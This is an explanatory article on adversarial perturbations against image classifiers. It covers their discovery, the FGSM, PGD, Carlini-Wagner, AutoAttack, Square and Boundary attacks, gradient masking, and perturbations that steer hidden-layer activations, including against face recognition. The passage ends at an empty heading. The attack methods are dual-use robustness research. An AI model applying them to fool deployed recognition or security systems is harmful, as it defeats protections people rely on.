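# How tiny changes to an image can control an image classifier, and what this means for images optimised to explain it

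## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how was it discovered?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied these perturbations most in image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. With the right perturbation, a photograph of a school bus still looks like a school bus to a person, but the classifier labels it "ostrich". Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Ian Goodfellow, the machine-learning researcher who coined that term, later came to prefer a wider meaning. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he includes any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and he also counts his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Most research keeps to the narrower case of a real image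 plus a small change.

### Images, units and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the image is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. One can think of an image of this size as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and of a perturbation as a short step from that point.

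A neural network turns this list into a label through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is one such sum with its function. Many vision networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position in the image. The filter's responses form a map of numbers called a channel. A unit is either a neuron or a channel, and its activation is the value (or map) it takes for a given image. The activations in a layer form a vector, written φ(x) for an image x. The last layer produces one score per class, a further function converts the scores into probabilities, and the network outputs the class with the highest score as the label.

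Training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For every weight in the network, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then nudges the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation can be done for the image's pixel values while the weights stay fixed. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) write as ∇ₓL(x, y) in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, for an image x with true class y. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. An attacker who has the network's weights can therefore calculate which pixels matter instead of guessing.

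Feature visualisation also uses such gradients. Researchers alter an image step by step until a chosen unit inside the network responds strongly, then study the image for clues to what the unit detects. Adversarial attacks search the same space of images, so what attackers have learned can help us judge how far to trust these visualisations.

### Measuring a perturbation

To say that a change is small, one needs a measure of size. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Two measures, called norms, dominate the field:

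- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

An attack usually has a perturbation budget, ε, that caps one of these norms. The budget is often an L∞ norm of 8/255, which lets a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale become anything from 92 to 108. All 150,528 values can change by this much at once. A change of eight steps is hard to see in any one place, but if every value moves by the full amount, the L2 norm of the change is about 12.2, the same as turning 49 pixels from black to white.

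L2 and L∞ can rank the same image changes differently. Goodfellow illustrated this with MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. He found a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart in L2. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel is a larger L2 change, at 4.8, yet it leaves a 4 clearly recognisable. In L∞, the noise is the smaller change, at 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart (he left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s). His intuition was that an L∞ cap stops the attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels, which is how one would erase a stroke or draw a new one.

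Asking people to label every attacked image would be slow and expensive, so researchers choose a budget ε small enough that the true class should not change, and keep the original label. Goodfellow called the resulting contest a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but is a poor model of most real security problems.

Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular answer chosen in advance, which is normally harder. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a face-recognition lock, who has to be mistaken for someone on the access list because being mistaken for a stranger won't open the door.

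### A search for explanations that went wrong

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, came across the effect in 2011. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, he recalled that he set it aside for almost two years, out of what he called laziness, and that he and his manager had at one point planned a paper on "blind spots" in neural networks. According to *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's (2017) history of the field, Szegedy's team was trying to interpret and visualise what deep networks had learned, not to study security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label and expected the object or its background to change in a meaningful way, but the changes were almost invisible.

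Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published the results in December 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Earlier that year, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues had used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files from machine-learning detectors and to make a simple classifier mistake a handwritten "3" for a "7". Attacks on spam filters date back to 2004. But *Intriguing properties of neural networks* made the problem famous, and in 2024 the machine-learning conference ICLR named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

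The title has the plural "properties" because the paper reports two findings. People often forget the first, which concerns the meaning of individual units, because the second became so well known.

### Units and random directions

Before 2013, researchers commonly studied what a unit detects by running a large set of images through the network and picking out the few that activated the unit most. If those images shared a theme, they took that theme to be what the unit detects. This practice assumes that each unit represents a distinct part of what the network has learned.

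Ranking images by a single unit means ranking them by one coordinate of the layer's activations φ(x). To test the assumption, Szegedy and colleagues instead ranked images by φ(x)·v, where v is a random direction that combines all the units in the layer with random weights. The images came from a held-out set not used in training.

The top images for random directions looked as coherent as those for single units. In a digit network, the top images for one unit were digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. The team repeated the test on AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition in classifying photographs into 1,000 classes. The top images for one unit showed white flowers, and those for random directions showed white dogs or dogs with brown heads. The team concluded that the meaning lies in the space of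 activations as a whole and not in the individual units.

This evidence rests on people looking at a handful of images and naming a theme. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), objected that people are very good at finding themes in anything, and cited an experiment in which participants found one even in random lists of words. He wanted to know how much meaning people would find in the same number of randomly chosen images, a baseline that the original paper lacks. A colleague in his reading group wondered whether single units might still give more typical examples than random directions do, which a glance at the pictures would not settle.

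Shalizi rightly applied his objection to both random directions and single units. If a theme among the top images is easy to find, then finding one is equally weak evidence that either carries meaning. The experiment therefore undercuts the usual argument that single units are special, because the method that was supposed to reveal their meaning gives the same kind of result for a direction drawn at random. It does not prove that units are arbitrary.

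The method has another limit, which leads to the second finding. Top images show how a unit behaves on a few natural pictures, but not on the far larger number of possible images that no camera has produced, including those that differ only slightly from the natural ones.

### The ostrich test

Szegedy and colleagues tested the seemingly safe assumption that an imperceptible change to an image won't change its label, so that a classifier will still label a photograph of a dog "dog". They used the gradient to search for the smallest perturbation that would make the classifier return a chosen wrong label.

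For AlexNet, they reported an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 images, with values on a 0-to-1 scale. This is a root-mean-square figure (the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values), so the typical change to one value was less than two steps out of 255. They had to magnify the perturbations ten times to make them visible in print. In the printed examples, which they stressed were picked at random, the target was always "ostrich, Struthio camelus". A car detector built on a very different network, which had learned from unlabelled YouTube frames, also stopped recognising cars after similar changes. For every network in the study and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

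The digit experiments showed that adversarial perturbations do more damage than much larger random noise. Perturbations with an average distortion of about 0.063 reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, makes digits barely legible, yet accuracy was still 51%. The search continued until each image was misclassified, so the 0% is less significant than the small size of the perturbations. Almost every small change to a digit is harmless, but a harmful one exists close by, in a direction that random noise almost never takes.

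### The same perturbation in another network

A perturbation built for one network might work only because of some accident of that network's training, such as its random initial weights, in which case it should have no effect on a different network. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues trained six small models on MNIST, perturbed training images to fool each one, and fed those images to the other five.

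Many of the images also caused errors in other networks. A network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the images built against the network with layers of 200 units, while random noise caused no errors, even at a larger distortion (0.1 rather than 0.065). Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker, at 6.6%. A heavily constrained linear classifier got 23.8% of the images built against the larger network wrong, but it already got 21.2% of its unmodified training images wrong.

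A harder test included a network trained on different images. The researchers split the MNIST training set into two separate halves of 30,000 images each. They trained two networks of different design on the first half and one on the second, then built perturbations against the first network.

| Change to the image | Errors in the network attacked | Errors in a different design, same half | Errors in the same design, other half |
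|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation at its minimal size (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same perturbation, scaled up to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At minimal size, the perturbation rarely fools the network trained on other data. This is partly because the search for the smallest possible change stops just after the first network's answer changes, and another network's answer may not change at exactly the same point. When the same perturbation is scaled up by about 60%, it fools that network on 43% of images, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. The two networks shared no training images but were vulnerable in some of the same directions, which is hard to explain as an accident of training. Sources disagree about who first showed that attacks transfer between models. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues, while Biggio and Roli point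 to the PDF experiments, in which attacks built on a substitute classifier also worked on the real one.

### The first guesses at a cause

Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation, and the one they suggested mostly restates the puzzle. They suggested that adversarial images are extremely improbable but densely spread, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so that one lies near virtually every test image even though ordinary sampling almost never produces one.

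They also calculated an upper limit on the factor by which each layer of AlexNet can multiply the difference between two inputs. The limits exceed 1 from the first layer on, so they allow a tiny difference in pixels to grow as it passes through the network. They acknowledged that an upper limit does not show that this growth happens. Shalizi found this part unpersuasive because such a limit describes the network over all possible inputs, whereas the puzzle is about what happens near particular images.

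Finally, they trained networks on a mix of ordinary digits and adversarial examples, continually replacing some of the adversarial examples with new ones. A small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of unmodified test digits, compared with 1.6% for the same network trained with a standard penalty on large weights. This improvement on unmodified digits is little evidence that the network resists new attacks. Shalizi suspected that the training might just be shifting the adversarial examples around.

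## How are the perturbations found?

A gradient attack needs an objective, which measures how close the network is to a wrong answer, and an optimiser, which adjusts the pixel values to improve that objective. The objective usually concerns the final label, but it can be based on any number the network calculates, including a hidden unit's activation. Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, while others limit the perturbation's size to ε and improve the objective as much as they can within that limit.

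### L-BFGS: the smallest change that works

The search behind the ostrich test is an optimisation problem. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,

where C(x) is the label the network returns and n is the number of pixel values. The last condition, a "box constraint", keeps every pixel value within the range of a real image.

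An optimiser can't work with the condition on the label directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no slope to follow. The team therefore replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c·‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, l) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The loss is low when the network gives l a high probability. The constant c sets how heavily the perturbation's size is weighted against the loss. If c is too large, the perturbation is too small to change the label, and if c is too small, the label changes but the perturbation is bigger than it needs to be. The team tried different values of c to find the smallest perturbation that gave the label l.

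For each value of c, they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose algorithm that estimates the curvature of an objective from its recent gradients. The method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (shaped like a single bowl). A neural network's loss is not convex, so a smaller perturbation than the one found may exist. The repeated optimisation also made the method too slow to use inside a training loop.

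### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up on finding the smallest perturbation and looked for a quick one within an L∞ budget. Close to the image x, with true class y, the loss is roughly linear in the change:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where g = ∇ₓL(x, y) is the gradient. The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible, with no δᵢ larger than ε in either direction. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The most that gᵢδᵢ can reach is ε|gᵢ|, which requires δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. Together these choices give

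δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation. The perturbation depends on the sign of each gᵢ, not its size, so a pixel value with almost no influence moves as far as the most influential one. With an L2 budget, the same reasoning gives a step along the gradient itself, δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂. For a targeted attack, the step goes the other way, to lower the loss for the target label.

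Although the method relies on a linear approximation, it finds the perturbation within the budget that increases the loss the most for logistic regression, a classifier that calculates a single weighted sum of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

They then attacked classifiers for all ten digits with the same budget. A shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers and uses the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities, misclassified 99.9% of the attacked test images. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A budget of 0.25 is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily.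 These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They show how easily a one-step attack could defeat an undefended network in 2014, but such an attack is a weak test of a network with defences.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and a full step of ε may go well beyond that region. The remedy is to take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues introduced this refinement in 2016, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into the field's main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD):

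x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α·sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves an image that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget this only means clipping. If a pixel value starts at 100 and the budget is 8, a step that takes it to 110 ends at 108. For an L2 budget, the projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε. (The attack climbs the loss, so the "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss.)

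A made-up problem with two pixel values shows why the extra steps help. Suppose an attacker wants to increase

F = x₁ + x₂ − 3·ReLU(x₂ − 0.05),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The attacker starts at (0, 0), may change each coordinate by up to 0.1, and succeeds if F rises above 0.12. Increasing x₁ always helps. Increasing x₂ helps until it reaches 0.05, after which F falls by 2 for every unit that x₂ rises.

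At (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 1), so the fast gradient sign method moves both coordinates to the limit. At (0.1, 0.1), the linear approximation predicts F = 0.2, but the true value is 0.2 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.05, and the attack fails. Projected steps of α = 0.05 go as follows:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Point before projection | Point after projection | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.10 |
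| 2 | (1, 1) | (0.10, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.05 |
| 3 | (1, −2) | (0.15, 0.05) | (0.10, 0.05) | 0.15 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (0.15, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.05 |

At exactly x₂ = 0.05, the table uses the usual software convention that ReLU has slope 0 at zero. The third step succeeds and reaches the highest value of F that the budget allows. The fourth step leaves that point, and with a fixed step size the search would alternate between the same two points forever. An attack should therefore keep the best point it has visited, which may not be the last.

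Many steps also work much better than one on real networks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tried to make Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, return randomly chosen target labels. One sign step succeeded for 2% of images, even with whichever ε worked best. Repeated small steps succeeded for 99%.

Climbing a loss can also end at a local peak that is lower than others nearby. Mądry and colleagues therefore started each run at a random point within the budget, and for their strongest tests they repeated the run from several starting points. To test how much the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The peaks were about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their losses were very similar,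 with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

Attacks that used more computation found more errors in an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples. At ε = 0.3, the network classified 95.6% of test images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the attack is reported with it.

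### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest perturbation, but with a different objective. Earlier attacks mostly used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a label. Carlini and Wagner worked instead with the logits, the raw class scores before the softmax function. Writing Z(x′)ᵢ for the logit of class i and t for the target class, their objective is

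f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

The difference inside the brackets is the strongest other class's lead over the target. It is positive while the target is behind and negative once the target is ahead. With κ = 0, raising the target's score further does not improve the objective once the two classes are level, so the optimiser can then focus on shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 5, the optimiser continues to raise the target's score relative to the other classes until the target leads by 5, which makes the wrong answer more confident and more likely to carry over to another network.

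The full problem is to minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ). The constant c now multiplies the objective instead of the distance, so a larger c puts more weight on fooling the classifier and less on keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner used a binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they wrote the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimised w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image without clipping.

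They compared seven objectives on MNIST before choosing this one. With cross-entropy, perturbations for randomly chosen targets were about 25% longer on average. This is because the slope of the target's probability rises from about one in a million near the original image to about one half near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large later on. The target's logit changes at a much steadier rate, so one value of c can work for the whole search.

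Their L∞ version of the attack could make Inception v3 assign a chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a difference of one step out of 255. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers can undo changes this small, so they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

### AutoAttack

All these attacks have settings, and bad settings make a defence look good. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a test with no settings to tune. AutoAttack runs four attacks:

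- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on a ratio of logits, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that crosses into each of those nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail on it.

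Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, starting at 2ε. It has set checkpoints, the first of which comes 22% of the way through the run. At each one, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far. In the two-pixel example, this rule would end the alternation, because only half the steps increase F.

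The ratio of logits deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. For an image of class y it is

−(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. (The targeted version has a slightly different denominator.) Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the network's decisions and leaves this ratio unchanged, but it can reduce the gradient of cross-entropy to zero.

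Croce and Hein tested 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% with the ratio of logits. The paper that introduced the model had reported 31.4%.

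RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack to score its entries. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls AutoAttack widely accepted, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommended it as a minimum test, not as the ultimate attack.

### Why a failed attack proves little

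An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper limit on the true figure. A lower limit requires a mathematical proof that covers every perturbation within the budget.

One common reason for failure is gradient masking, in which the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction although adversarial examples are still close by. The classic example is defensive distillation, a defence from 2015. It trains a network with all logits divided by a "temperature" of, say, 100 before the softmax function, then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The second network is then used with the temperature set back to 1. This defence reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

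Carlini and Wagner traced this to the second network's logits, which had become much larger in training so that its answers could be confident despite the division by 100. Their absolute values added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. If the correct class's logit leads by 10 in an ordinary network, the runner-up is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, times as probable, which is small but usable. If the lead is 1,000, the relative probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero too, so the attack can't use it to choose how to change the image.

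Their own attack uses the logits directly, and it succeeded on every image. It needed somewhat longer perturbations than on ordinary networks. For random targets, the average L2 norm rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Distillation therefore gave far less protection than one would expect from the 0.5% figure.

Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in classifiers that nobody had tried to protect. Training on voting data had made them so confident that the same rounding problem appeared. A ratio of logits solved it, but the ratio had to be modified because the standard version needs at least three classes and these models had two.

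Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes gradients useless. They identified three causes and found a way round each:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The defence includes a step without a usable slope, such as rounding | Run the step as normal, but replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient |
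| Stochastic gradients | The defence changes the image or network at random, so one gradient is a poor guide | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The defence passes the image through a long loop of calculations before classifying it | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the loop |

The approximation for shattered gradients can be very crude. Many defences clean up an image before classifying it, and the cleaned image looks much like the original, so Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step of the attack, but good enough to find a perturbation over many steps.

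They also listed five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with full access.
- An unlimited budget does not lead to 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not lead to more success.

None of these should happen if the gradient search is working. For example, an attacker with full access can do anything that an outsider can. Mądry and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

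"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new techniques broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh, reducing accuracy to 55%. The other two used adversarial training, and the paper did not find that they relied on obfuscated gradients.

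Gradient masking still occurs, although researchers now know its warning signs. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defence that compresses images before classification. The defence resisted attacks that used its own gradients, but failed against attacks that used approximate gradients and attacks that used none. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists further cases, including TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training that masks gradients under certain settings.

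### Attacks without the network's gradient

The broken defences suggest that the gradient helps an attacker find adversarial examples but doesn't create them. Attacking a network without using its gradient tests this more directly.

A transfer attack finds perturbations using a substitute network, then applies them to the target. It is weaker than a direct attack, and how much weaker depends on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had an accuracy of 87.3% on unmodified images. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Perturbations from an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, while those from a copy trained only on ordinary images barely lowered it, to 86.0%.

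Other attackers query the target and look only at its output. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack of this kind that needs the class scores. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe by +ε or −ε at random. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts each colour channel within it by +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

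With ε = 0.05, or about 13 out of 255, the attack fooled ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet network, on every test image the network had originally classified correctly, taking 73 queries on average. For VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the initial stripes were enough for at least half of the images. Random patterns can evidently fool a network if they have the right structure. Replacing the squares with scattered pixels and choosing each sign independently raised the average for ResNet-50 from 73 queries to 401.

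The Square Attack also works where gradient masking defeats PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that had been trained against L∞ attacks, using an L2 budget of 2.5. PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 69.2% with one run and 36.0% with 100 restarts, while the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that an attack can work without even the scores, using only the final label. Its Boundary Attack starts from an image the network already labels wrongly, such as random noise, and moves towards the original photograph in small random steps. At each step it tries a random sideways move followed by a small move closer, and rejects any move that would restore the correct label. As Wiyatno and colleagues describe it, the image first travels towards the boundary between the classes and then along it.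 The attack adjusts the size of its sideways moves so that about half of them keep the wrong label.

The Boundary Attack found small perturbations even on distilled networks, where the fast gradient sign method failed. It also fooled two commercial systems from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, though most of these perturbations were larger and some left slightly visible noise.

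For ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were about 15% longer than those of DeepFool, a gradient attack, and shorter than those of Carlini and Wagner's method. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million predictions per image, while DeepFool needed about 44 passes through the network, counting both predictions and gradient calculations.

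## How far can a small perturbation push a hidden layer?

The attacks described so far aim to change the label. Many different patterns of hidden activation lead to the label "ostrich", so an attack can produce that label while leaving much of the hidden activity unchanged. A harder test is to choose target activations for a whole hidden layer, which means thousands of numbers, and look for a small perturbation that produces them.

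### Giving one image the activations of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, tried this with pairs of photographs. The result should look like the first photograph, the source, and have the activations of the second, the guide. Writing φₖ(x) for the activations of layer k, they solved

minimise ‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x_guide)‖₂² subject to ‖x − x_source‖∞ ≤ ε.

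The objective does not include a label. The paper optimises it with a version of L-BFGS that enforces the pixel limits, usually with ε = 10 out of 255, and calls the resulting images feature adversaries.

Most of the tests used CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. Progress is the distance from the altered image's activations to the guide's, divided by the distance from the source's to the guide's. A ratio of 1 means no progress and 0 means an exact match. The table gives average ratios for an early convolutional layer (Conv2), a pooled and rescaled version of it (Norm2) and the last hidden layer (FC7). The last two columns are for an untrained copy of the network with random weights.

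| Layer | Values in the layer | Trained, ε = 5 | Trained, ε = 10 | Trained, ε = 25 | Untrained, ε = 10 | Untrained, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Norm2 | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

At ε = 10, the perturbation removed 88% of the distance in FC7 but only about a third of it in Conv2. Success in FC7 hardly depended on the choice of photographs. Even at ε = 5, the perturbation removed more than 20% of the distance in all but 0.1% of more than 20,000 pairs.

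Distances in a space of 4,096 dimensions are hard to interpret, so Sabour and colleagues also compared nearest neighbours. For 100 pairs, they found the three images closest to the guide in FC7 and the three closest to the altered image, leaving out the guide itself. The two sets were identical in 71% of cases and shared at least two images in 95%. In five other networks, including GoogLeNet and two trained to recognise scenes, all three images matched in 72% to 91% of cases. At ε = 10, 92% of the altered images had also moved further from their source in FC7 than two images of the source's class are from each other on average.

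CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 of 100 pairs and the source's label in none. Other networks misclassified 54% of these images on average, but usually not as the guide's class, so the match to the guide was largely specific to the network under attack.

Ordinary label attacks disturb the hidden layers much less than feature attacks do. Of the FC7 units active for either the source or the altered image, 39% were active for both after a label attack, compared with 12% after a feature attack. In the first convolutional layer, the figures were 94% and 78%. The activations from feature attacks also looked typical, in that they fitted a statistical model of the guide's neighbours well, while those from label attacks did not fit the same kind of model around their own nearest neighbour.

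A third check reconstructed a picture from the activations in a single layer. For an image altered to match its guide in FC7, reconstructions from early layers resembled the source and those from late layers resembled the guide. In almost all cases, the guide began to appear at the layer the attack had targeted. When the target was the third convolutional layer, the reconstruction from that layer mixed the two pictures.

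This change through the network may make the attack detectable. In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) built a detector that follows an image through 16 points in a face-recognition network and measures its distance from each known person at each point. They trained it on label attacks, and it also worked on feature attacks. But they noted that attackers have found ways past many earlier detectors.

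The table shows that FC7 is easy to move in this network even without training. Random weights made the match somewhat worse at ε = 10, but when the team made the random weights orthogonal (so that their directions do not overlap), the FC7 ratio was 0.12, the same as after training. The team suggested that the architecture may be a significant factor. The method did not always work. With handwritten digits and low-resolution images, it sometimes needed such a large budget that traces of the guide became visible, and it often failed in FC7 after CaffeNet had been retrained to recognise photographic styles.

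### Other targets and a fixed starting image

A guide's activations are an easy target in one respect, because at least one image, the guide itself, produces them. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) gives the objective for any target vector t. Layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS) calculates the gradient of ½‖t − φₖ(x)‖² with respect to the image, rescales it so that its largest entry is 1, and steps against it, repeating until the activations are close enough to t.

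They tested LOTS on a face-recognition network and 2,622 people. Each target was the average of the activations from up to 50 photographs of one person, which may not match the activations from any single photograph. Starting from 12 other faces, LOTS reached every target in systems that accept a face when its activations are close enough to a stored average, with a threshold that let through only one impostor in 1,000. When the network's own classifier had to identify the altered image as the target person, LOTS succeeded about 98% of the time within its limit of 500 steps. The 41 to 45 failures per starting face involved mostly the same people, whom the team suspected the network already recognised poorly. These experiments show that LOTS can get within a threshold of averages of real activations. They did not test randomly chosen vectors, although the formula allows them.

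Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, altered one photograph of a tray of food to match the activations of 1,000 other photographs, making a separate version for each. They then passed these versions to systems that use those activations to describe an image or answer questions about it. Two captioning systems gave the altered tray exactly the same caption as the target photograph in 56.9% and 50.3% of cases, and a question-answering system gave the same answer in 72.8%. Many of the captions that didn't match exactly still overlapped heavily.

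These changes were larger than in most attacks. The noise levels Chaturvedi and Garain report correspond to a typical change of roughly 11 to 16 steps out of 255. An attack aimed directly at the output of one of the captioning systems succeeded more often, 95.1% of the time, with a typical change of less than one step. Matching a whole layer is much harder than producing one sentence. The match was also specific to the network, as it was for Sabour and colleagues. When the other captioning system received the 1,000 images made for the first, it produced only 15 different captions, all suited to a tray of food.

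Small perturbations can also control i-RevNet, an invertible network, which never gives two different images exactly the same activations. With ε = 2 out of 255, Chaturvedi and Garain's altered starting image received the target's label for 86 of 100 targets, rising to 99 at ε = 5 and all 100 at ε = 10. Invertibility rules out an exact match, but very different images can still have very similar activations.

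### Vision transformers and CLIP

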